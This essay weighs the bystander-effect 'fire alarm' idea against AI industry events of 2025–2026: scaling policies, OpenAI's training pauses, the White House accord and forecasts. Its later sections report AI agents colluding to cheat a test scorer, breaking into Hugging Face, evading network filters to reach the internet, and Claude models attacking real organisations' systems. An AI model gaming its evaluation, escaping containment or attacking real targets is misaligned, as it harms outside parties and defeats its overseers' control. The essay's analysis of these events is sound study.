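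Grace and Yudkowsky differ less in their advice than in their theories. Grace warns against reasoning that because no alarm will ever come, one might as well flee now. She compares this to someone who thinks the world might be round and decides to believe it now because no event will ever prove it to everybody at once. That person should weigh the evidence, allowing for the pressure to agree with everyone else. This is good advice, but Yudkowsky's 2017 essay was mostly aimed at people who already planned to work on the problem once a clear signal came, and he can fairly tell them that they need a different plan.

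### Ways to free people, including building an alarm

Grace uses "groupstruck" for anyone held back in any way by other people watching, and she suggests sixteen remedies. A person can do some of these alone. He can voice his own worries so that others don't have to go first, and respond to other people's odd-sounding worries with curiosity instead of laughter. He can also write down in advance what would make him act, so that he will at least notice if his standards slip.

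Other remedies give people an excuse to act. A prestigious association or a good party gives them another reason to join a cause, and a survey gives them something to cite. Describing a precaution differently can also help. During the pandemic, a cautious person could say he was showing respect for frontline workers rather than protecting himself. Grace also suggests discussing a worry with one person, then with a small group, and only then in front of a large audience.

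A few of her ideas have obvious drawbacks. Making a fear political, for example, may make it harder for people on the other side to accept. She presents all of her ideas as guesses and has not tested them.

The most ambitious remedy is to build an alarm. Fire alarms work partly because people have agreed on what they mean and made rules about them. Grace doubts that anyone would run outside at the sound of a natural object that was equally sensitive to fire. She thinks social events, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking announcing that AI was a problem, were more like fire alarms in this respect than AlphaGo's victories were.

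For AI, she proposes that people choose measurable benchmarks before the social pressure begins, get respected authorities to agree on what each one means and what precautions should follow, and then publicise how close the technology has come. She adds that the benchmarks needn't be accurate, just as a smoke alarm can be useful even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off. She also suggests giving AI companies the equivalent of a fire warden, someone with the authority to stop a project.

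### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Several companies have tried something like this. Anthropic (2023) adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September of that year, publicly committing to a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

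The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development or delaying release if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

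This was close to what Grace had proposed, because Anthropic chose a threshold and a response in advance. Anthropic (2026) writes that it had also seen the thresholds as possible turning points for the whole industry. When a model reached one, the company would use the evidence to urge governments and other developers to act.

The thresholds worked better inside Anthropic than outside it. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says it developed better ways of blocking dangerous content because of the policy. When it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Within months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. This agreement is some evidence against Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that the next person to propose a signal would propose something completely different.

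But the thresholds did little to create agreement about the danger. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

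Ambiguity also affected the threshold for AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. People can agree on whether a fire alarm is ringing even when they disagree about what it means, but even the company that set this threshold was not always sure whether a model had crossed it.

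Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of its competitors from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

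On LessWrong, readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debated whether Anthropic's earlier promises meant it would pause even if no other company did. Anthropic largely settles the question in version 3.0, where it says the earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did.

Besides ambiguous tests, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest security standard it described was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A clearer alarm would not have made those requirements easier to meet.

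Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In Granovetter's terms, the company had promised to leave the room by itself if necessary, and now promises to leave only if it has a clear lead or the others have already left. If every leading company adopted only the second condition, each could wait indefinitely for the others to leave first.

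Anthropic partly replaced the old commitments with regular reports on risk and nonbinding public goals, and it grades its own progress on the goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Public goals give people something to point to, as Grace recommends, but missing one would not oblige Anthropic to stop training a model.

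Anthropic has also kept changing its threshold for automated research. In February, a model would meet it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, the company clarified that this meant faster progress in AI's overall capabilities, not more productive researchers. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may well be improvements, but a threshold that keeps changing is a poor source of the common knowledge that a fire alarm provides.

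The April version also made explicit that Anthropic could still pause when its policy didn't require it to. It did so in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

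This looks more like Grace's gradual escalation than a response to an alarm. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that AI companies must slow down. Two months later, his company did so without waiting for its competitors. This is only one case, and the delay is short. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so the delay will do little to reassure people who think a long halt is necessary.

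Amodei now wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, Ortutay reports. Anthropic would not promise to do this alone. A law would give the thresholds the authority that Grace thinks makes people obey real fire alarms. Regulators would still have to decide when a model had reached a threshold, which Anthropic has found hard to do even with its own models.

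## Institutions and states in place of three students

Companies and governments will make most decisions about whether to slow AI down. The smoke study is a poor guide to how rival companies or rival states treat one another. It is more useful for understanding what happens inside each of them, where a worried employee has to decide whether to tell a manager.

### What changes when the actors are organisations

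Diffusion of responsibility ought to be weaker in an AI company than in the waiting room, because the company assigns people to manage the risks. Each student had no duty to watch for fire and little to judge the smoke by except the reactions of two strangers. An AI company has specialist staff and written procedures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

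Formal duties can also bring worries into the open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to people who buy their shares, so the warning took no courage to write and doesn't show how worried its writers were.

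| | Student in the smoke study | AI company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose job it is to respond | Nobody's in particular | Safety staff and executives | Agencies and political leaders |
| Who can take a report | The staff of the building | A government, if it is willing | Nobody with power over all states |
| Result of acting alone | He is safe and others deal with the smoke | Rivals' systems can still harm it | Other states' systems can still harm it |
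| How many must act | One | Every company near the frontier | Every state able to build such systems |
| Ways to agree | A remark | Contracts and shared standards | Treaties and informal understandings |

The table describes a general slowdown. A company can still fix its own security without anyone else's help.

Companies do have an authority above them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. But an executive who asks Washington to slow the whole industry reaches officials who also want to stay ahead of China, whereas the staff who heard a student's report of smoke presumably wanted only to keep the building safe. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of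 latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The number of actors needed also affects what can be inferred from inaction. In the smoke study, one report was enough. If three students each reported 75% of the time, as the lone students did, at least one would report in about 98% of trials. All three would report in only about 42% of trials (0.75³), and in a group of six, all six would report in about 18%. These figures assume that the students decide independently, without being embarrassed or misled by each other's calm. So if six companies fail to slow down together, that alone is not evidence of a bystander effect among them.

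The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because companies can make their promises depend on one another's. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and that they could learn from the nuclear industry how to regulate themselves. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also had a federal regulator that could close a plant, and most sold electricity in separate territories, so a careful operator rarely lost customers to a careless one. AI companies do not have separate territories, and so far they have only part of the federal oversight that the utilities had.

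### Silence inside organisations

The best argument for keeping the analogy is that an organisation acts only when people in it decide to, and those people often work in small groups where they can watch one another. At OpenAI, a few leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and any of them might hesitate to be the first to suggest stopping an expensive training run. One employee's report may also be enough to start a response, and there is somebody senior to receive it. The inside of a company resembles the waiting room in both these ways, while the industry as a whole does not.

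Management researchers have studied this kind of hesitation for decades. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often withhold concerns because they share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They traced this belief partly to managers who dislike bad news and assume that they know best. Their paper was theoretical, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, of whom 34 (85%) recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them.

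That reason is close to Yudkowsky's explanation of the smoke study. But the 85% figure is less striking than it looks, because almost anyone who has worked for several years can remember holding back once. It doesn't measure how often employees keep quiet. These employees also knew that something was wrong, whereas the students who stayed in the room had decided that the smoke was harmless. And an employee who offends a boss can lose a promotion, which is a stronger reason to stay silent than brief awkwardness among strangers.

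In *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), Insiya Hussain and colleagues tested for a bystander effect directly, using a survey at a large company and experiments. People were less likely to raise a problem with those in charge when they thought their peers knew about it too. In one experiment, participants who believed that only they knew were about two and a half times as likely to speak up. The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. So the research supports the idea that groups of employees keep quiet about known dangers, but mostly because they fear the boss and rely on colleagues to speak up. Latané and Darley's preferred explanation, that calm faces persuade people there is no danger, plays a smaller part.

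According to Basu, the New York Times reported at the end of September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, somebody did report the danger, and the people in charge did too little about it. The smoke study can't explain such a failure, because the researchers told every student who reported the smoke that someone would take care of it.

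Some employees at these companies have spoken up too. More than 1,000, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). A petition works well against pluralistic ignorance because everyone who signs can see who else has. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, went further, writing that those who build AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He can't speak for all of them, but after September a worried engineer at either of his former employers would have found it hard to believe that no one else there was worried.

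*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system, which pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, whereas the students treated it as a reason to stay in their chairs. But the system pages three teams, and the evidence from Hussain and colleagues suggests that each may be tempted to leave the decision to the other two.

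### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The two main reasons it gave were that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach this threshold, whether or not the company plans to release them.

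Much of this looks like duty, since OpenAI had written down what it would do at a certain point and concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached it. The break-in had already led OpenAI to stop some research in July. Outside pressure probably helped too, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading labs. OpenAI would rather present the pause as responsible planning than as a response to bad publicity, so we can't tell from its own account how much each contributed.

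The break-in did not act as a fire alarm for the whole industry. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If everyone had taken the incident to mean pausing was now acceptable, Anthropic would have had an unusually good opportunity to pause too.

OpenAI's decision also counts against the view that no company will stop unless its rivals do. It paused some of its most important training alone, and its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored work uses. But the pause exposed it to competitors for only two weeks, so the episode doesn't show that a company would accept a long pause alone.

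The second pause had a more definite cause. On 20 September an agent meant to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written argument that the work was safe enough to continue. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The wider pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

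The warning was clear, unlike smoke that might have been steam, because the safety case depended on an assumption that had proved false. This is close to a fire alarm for a single company, and it led to a pause even though the agent did no reported harm. Other pressures may also have contributed. Condon reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, while lawmakers were already pressing AI labs to slow down.

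### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that every frontier company should behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

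That sounds like a response to a shared signal, but Anthropic already knew about the break-in in August and saw no need to slow down then. More evidence had arrived since, and Amodei links to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, published on 26 August, that described how the agents had worked together. Coxon had also resigned four days before the essay appeared, and the public reaction was large. Amodei's reasons may well be sincere, but the timing makes it impossible to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the pressure.

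Amodei was not the first to speak, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage from early September in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This is much like the gradual escalation Grace described.

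By that evening the heads of three rival companies had each said in public that AI development should slow down, and each knew the others had. In the waiting room, this would probably have been enough to get the smoke reported, because once three students have agreed aloud that it looks like a fire, only one of them has to get up and report it. The companies did not then agree to slow down together. Seventeen days later they signed an accord at the White House on controls and audits.

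This is good evidence that hidden worry was not the main obstacle to cooperation between the companies. Amodei's plan suggests that competition and legal limits were larger obstacles. The plan's first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and the third is for governments to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take without giving up its place in the race. Limiting its progress could put that place at risk, and Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

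A sceptic could give the three men's agreement little weight, since praising a slowdown is much easier for a chief executive than carrying one out. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. If the critics are right, we can infer little from the public statements about what the companies' leaders privately believe. But the comparison with the students would still be weak, because the leaders would be acting out of commercial calculation rather than embarrassment.

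Companies can nevertheless influence one another towards caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, so it is weaker evidence than an independent account would be. But it suggests that companies watch their rivals closely for things that might draw staff away, and that a company others copy can spread precautions as well as the impression that nothing is wrong.

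### The White House accord

The clearest bargain of the year is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it is voluntary.

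Outside pressure brought the parties together. The accord followed a run of alarming incidents, and the president assembled the companies at one table. Robles (2026) notes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration also made clear it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord required little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already promised to give outside evaluators access. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

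One advantage of signing together, rather than making six separate promises, is that every company knows the others have made the same commitment. Signing doesn't show whether the others are keeping it, but the outside evaluators might. Evaluators could also give worried employees someone outside the company to talk to. But the evaluators may not be able to stop anything, since the accord is voluntary and, as Basu notes, refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

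Basu sums up the terms of the accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". "Project optimism" is his description, but if the signatories do feel obliged to sound cheerful, their public calm is weaker evidence of safety.

OpenAI had asked for something stronger three weeks earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that AI companies "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks and that Congress should make safety requirements mandatory. Lehane also wanted common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. A company has a reason to ask for a law that binds its rivals, because the law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A student in the experiment had no such reason to ask for a rule that would make everyone leave the room with him.

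### The United States and China

No government stands above the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so they have no equivalent of the person who takes the report in the experiment. In late September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House said the two countries had agreed to open a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue, to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

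Shared alarm can't explain this. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But a government can want a hotline without a worried president. In the earlier arithmetic, acting is worthwhile whenever its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and a hotline costs so little that even a small chance of a dangerous incident would justify it. Slowing down costs far more, and Trump refused to do it, saying that America was leading China "by a lot" and meant to keep it that way.

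A student who reported the smoke could leave the problem to the staff outside the waiting room. An American official who uses the channel to report an incident to Beijing can't do the same, because the Chinese official who answers can share information or offer help but has no power over an American company. Each country remains responsible for its own companies and can still be harmed by incidents at the other country's companies.

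Governments may also be slow for reasons unrelated to embarrassment or rivalry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A legislature can recognise a danger, discuss it openly and still take too long to pass a law. On this account, procedure causes the delay, and stronger warnings would help only if they persuaded legislators to skip some steps.

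## Danger over years in place of minutes

The students in the smoke study were strangers who barely spoke, and they had at most six minutes to report the smoke. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than twenty years. Over a period that long, people have far more chances to speak up than the students did, but they also have much longer to get used to the warning signs.

### If the trials had gone on

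In Latané and Darley's experiment, 38% of three-student groups reported the smoke within the six minutes allowed. If the trials had continued, and a silent group had remained as likely to report the smoke in each further six minutes as in the first six, about 85% of groups would have reported it within 24 minutes and 99% within an hour. If the silent students had instead made up their minds that the smoke was steam, the figure would have stayed at 38%.

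The timing of the reports slightly favours the first guess. Two of the groups' three reports came after the fourth minute, while none of the six lone students still in the room by then ever reported the smoke. But two reports are very few, and the thickening smoke may have prompted them.

Given years rather than six minutes, people can also talk the danger over, as Grace describes, and measure it instead of glancing at one another. Strangers become colleagues, which probably helps, since friends intervened more often than strangers in one early bystander experiment. New people arrive who haven't spent years looking unworried, and someone can write a rule for next time. But newcomers learn what is normal from the people already there, whose own sense of normal can drift.

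### Getting used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite a known problem with its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints, had been damaged on earlier flights, but those flights all returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. As Geraghty explains in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, people gradually come to accept a practice they once thought unacceptable, because they keep repeating it and nothing terrible happens. Nobody has to intend harm. People at NASA had great faith in the backup seals, and a firm rule against launching below 53°F (12°C) gave way to the vaguer view that colder weather was "in the direction of badness". Challenger launched below 53°F, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

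The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would succeed about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

Engineers at the company that made the boosters objected the night before the launch, so silence was not the main problem here. They were arguing with people who had already accepted damaged seals many times. It is as if smoke came into the waiting room every day for years, slightly thicker each month, and people compared it with the day before instead of with clean air.

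The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) connects Rehberger's essay with his own worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison asks whether anyone will care about this weakness while there are no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm.

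False alarms are a different problem, because the danger was never there. Grace quotes a Twitter user who predicted that her apartment complex would one day have a real fire and that she would ignore the alarm because it went off so often. Her reaction is partly reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster of doom is equally likely to be good, with half of his warnings correct, or bad, with one in a hundred correct. The listener should give the first warning about a 26% chance of being right. After five false alarms, the listener should give the sixth less than a 3% chance.

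Learning from past warnings works badly for human extinction. If a warning that AI was about to kill everyone were correct, nobody would be left to look back on it, so the record of such warnings can only contain false alarms, however large the danger is. Warnings about lesser events can come true while people are still alive to notice, and some did in 2026.

### The smoke of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand why, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra (2026) recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them worked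 together on the attack. Most were trying to learn how OpenAI's automated system scored the test, so that they could cheat it. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately.

Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last clear one, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what happened. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues more calmly that the attack was mostly a failure of containment, and that familiar cybersecurity principles still determine how such cases turn out. A reader of Cotra's post wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to finish their task. These views are compatible, since badly contained agents can also be badly behaved. But a company that blames the containment will improve it, while one that blames the agents' behaviour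 may decide to train more slowly.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

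Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models believed they were in a simulation and had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident and revised that explanation. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The students in the waiting room settled on a harmless explanation in the six minutes they had, whereas Anthropic had about six weeks and moved from a fairly harmless explanation to a more worrying one.

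Anthropic added that this was not a new kind of misalignment, because earlier reports on its models had described milder forms. That is little reassurance, since damaged O-rings were familiar too. But Anthropic also called the incidents serious and added new tests. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Coming to accept 30% because the figure used to be 80% would be a clear case of the normalisation of deviance.

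The public reacted most strongly to a resignation. Jacob Coxon's September post about leaving Anthropic got roughly 100 million views or more, though surely from fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The argument had hardly changed, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience for an explanation. By September, many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills.

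He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. People would then be copying one another's alarm, rather than their calm as in the waiting room. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't tell whether Coxon is right from the size of his audience.

Public opinion may also have changed less than the attention suggests. In October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But at the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the summer's disclosures.

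### Two slow dangers on which people acted

People have acted on uncertain dangers that developed over years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Other researchers had already suggested that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict the gases.

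Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that countries had agreed to the protocol on the strength of an unproven theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, he said, and the computer models' results changed each time scientists refined them. European companies and governments resisted. During the talks, the Americans came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French chemical company.

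The main complication is the ozone hole. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the hole, because programmers had set the computers to reject such low readings as errors.

Accounts differ on how much the discovery mattered. Benedick says most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, and dates the proof that CFCs were responsible to March 1988, six months after the signing. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, describes the discovery as a spur to the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) treats the 1985 paper as the finding that CFCs were to blame. The first two accounts are compatible,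 since the hole could have frightened governments before anyone had proved what caused it. The hole was smoke in Yudkowsky's sense, a sign open to argument, and governments still acted on it.

But the ozone case also gives some reason not to wait for evidence. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled with no visible effect on ozone before ozone levels suddenly collapsed.

Biologists responded faster to the possible dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to do it after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns.

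Grace (2015) describes what followed in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study she wrote six years before her reply to Yudkowsky. Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to have the risks examined. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and everyone kept to it. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. No disaster had occurred, but Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the scientists were "terrified" that they might create diseases by accident.

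The conference has become a "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves (Hurlbut, *Taking responsibility*, 2025). But three eminent scientists, including James Watson, voted against the organisers' document. The guidelines became looser as new information emerged, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research. This suggests the danger was smaller than the biologists had feared, which makes them rather like the lone students who promptly reported a harmless vapour. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can act early, but not that they can tell which dangers are real.

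| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could measure | Ozone and chlorine in the atmosphere | Little at first | Abilities and behaviour in tests, with disputed meaning |
| What they restricted | Eight chemicals at first | Certain experiments, then laboratory practice | No agreed limit on training |
| Who could enforce it | Governments | Bodies that funded research | Governments, if they chose to |
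| Time they thought they had | Decades | Unclear | Estimates run from a few years to several decades |

Benedick thought governments could not have agreed on ozone without data that they all accepted. About 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year on one assessment. Researchers could do something similar for AI, but it would be harder, because a model may behave differently outside a test. Unlike the atmosphere, AI models also change while people study them, because companies replace them every few months.

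The biologists had an advantage because the people who were worried also led their small field. In 2015 Grace noted that AI researchers seldom led efforts on AI risk. That difference has narrowed, now that the heads of leading companies are calling for a slower pace. But public agencies paid for much of the early DNA research and could attach conditions, whereas AI companies pay for their own. The moratorium also lasted only about seven months, and biologists could carry on with the rest of their work.

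### The 2017 predictions so far

Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay includes several predictions about how people would talk as AGI approached. They have not all fared equally well.

| Prediction in 2017 | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about timing will last almost to the end | Right so far, but the end isn't known |
| Sceptics will say AI can't hold a sensible conversation or write computer science papers | Wrong about both abilities |
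| Heads of major research groups will still dismiss fears of extinction | Wrong about several of the most important |
| Talk of imminent AGI will never be free of embarrassment | Mostly wrong about talk, undecided about action |
| Any panic will arise by coincidence and concern trivial dangers | Wrong about the danger, partly right about coincidence |

People still disagree about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May about a commercial AI system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050,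 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 2047.

People at the leading labs tend to expect powerful AI much sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But some of the gap may come from definitions. An AI system could be very dangerous without outperforming nearly all therapists or lawyers. Strictly speaking, the panel was also forecasting when its own members would agree that AI had reached that level, which could take a while.

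The forecasts can also be closer than they seem. Multiplying the panel's two medians gives very roughly a 20% chance of its milestone by 2039. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. If he thought AGI by 2036 would have a 50% chance of ending in extinction, he would need to put the chance of AGI by then at just over 20%. That is only somewhat sooner than the panel expects, so most of the disagreement could be about what AGI would do rather than when it will arrive.

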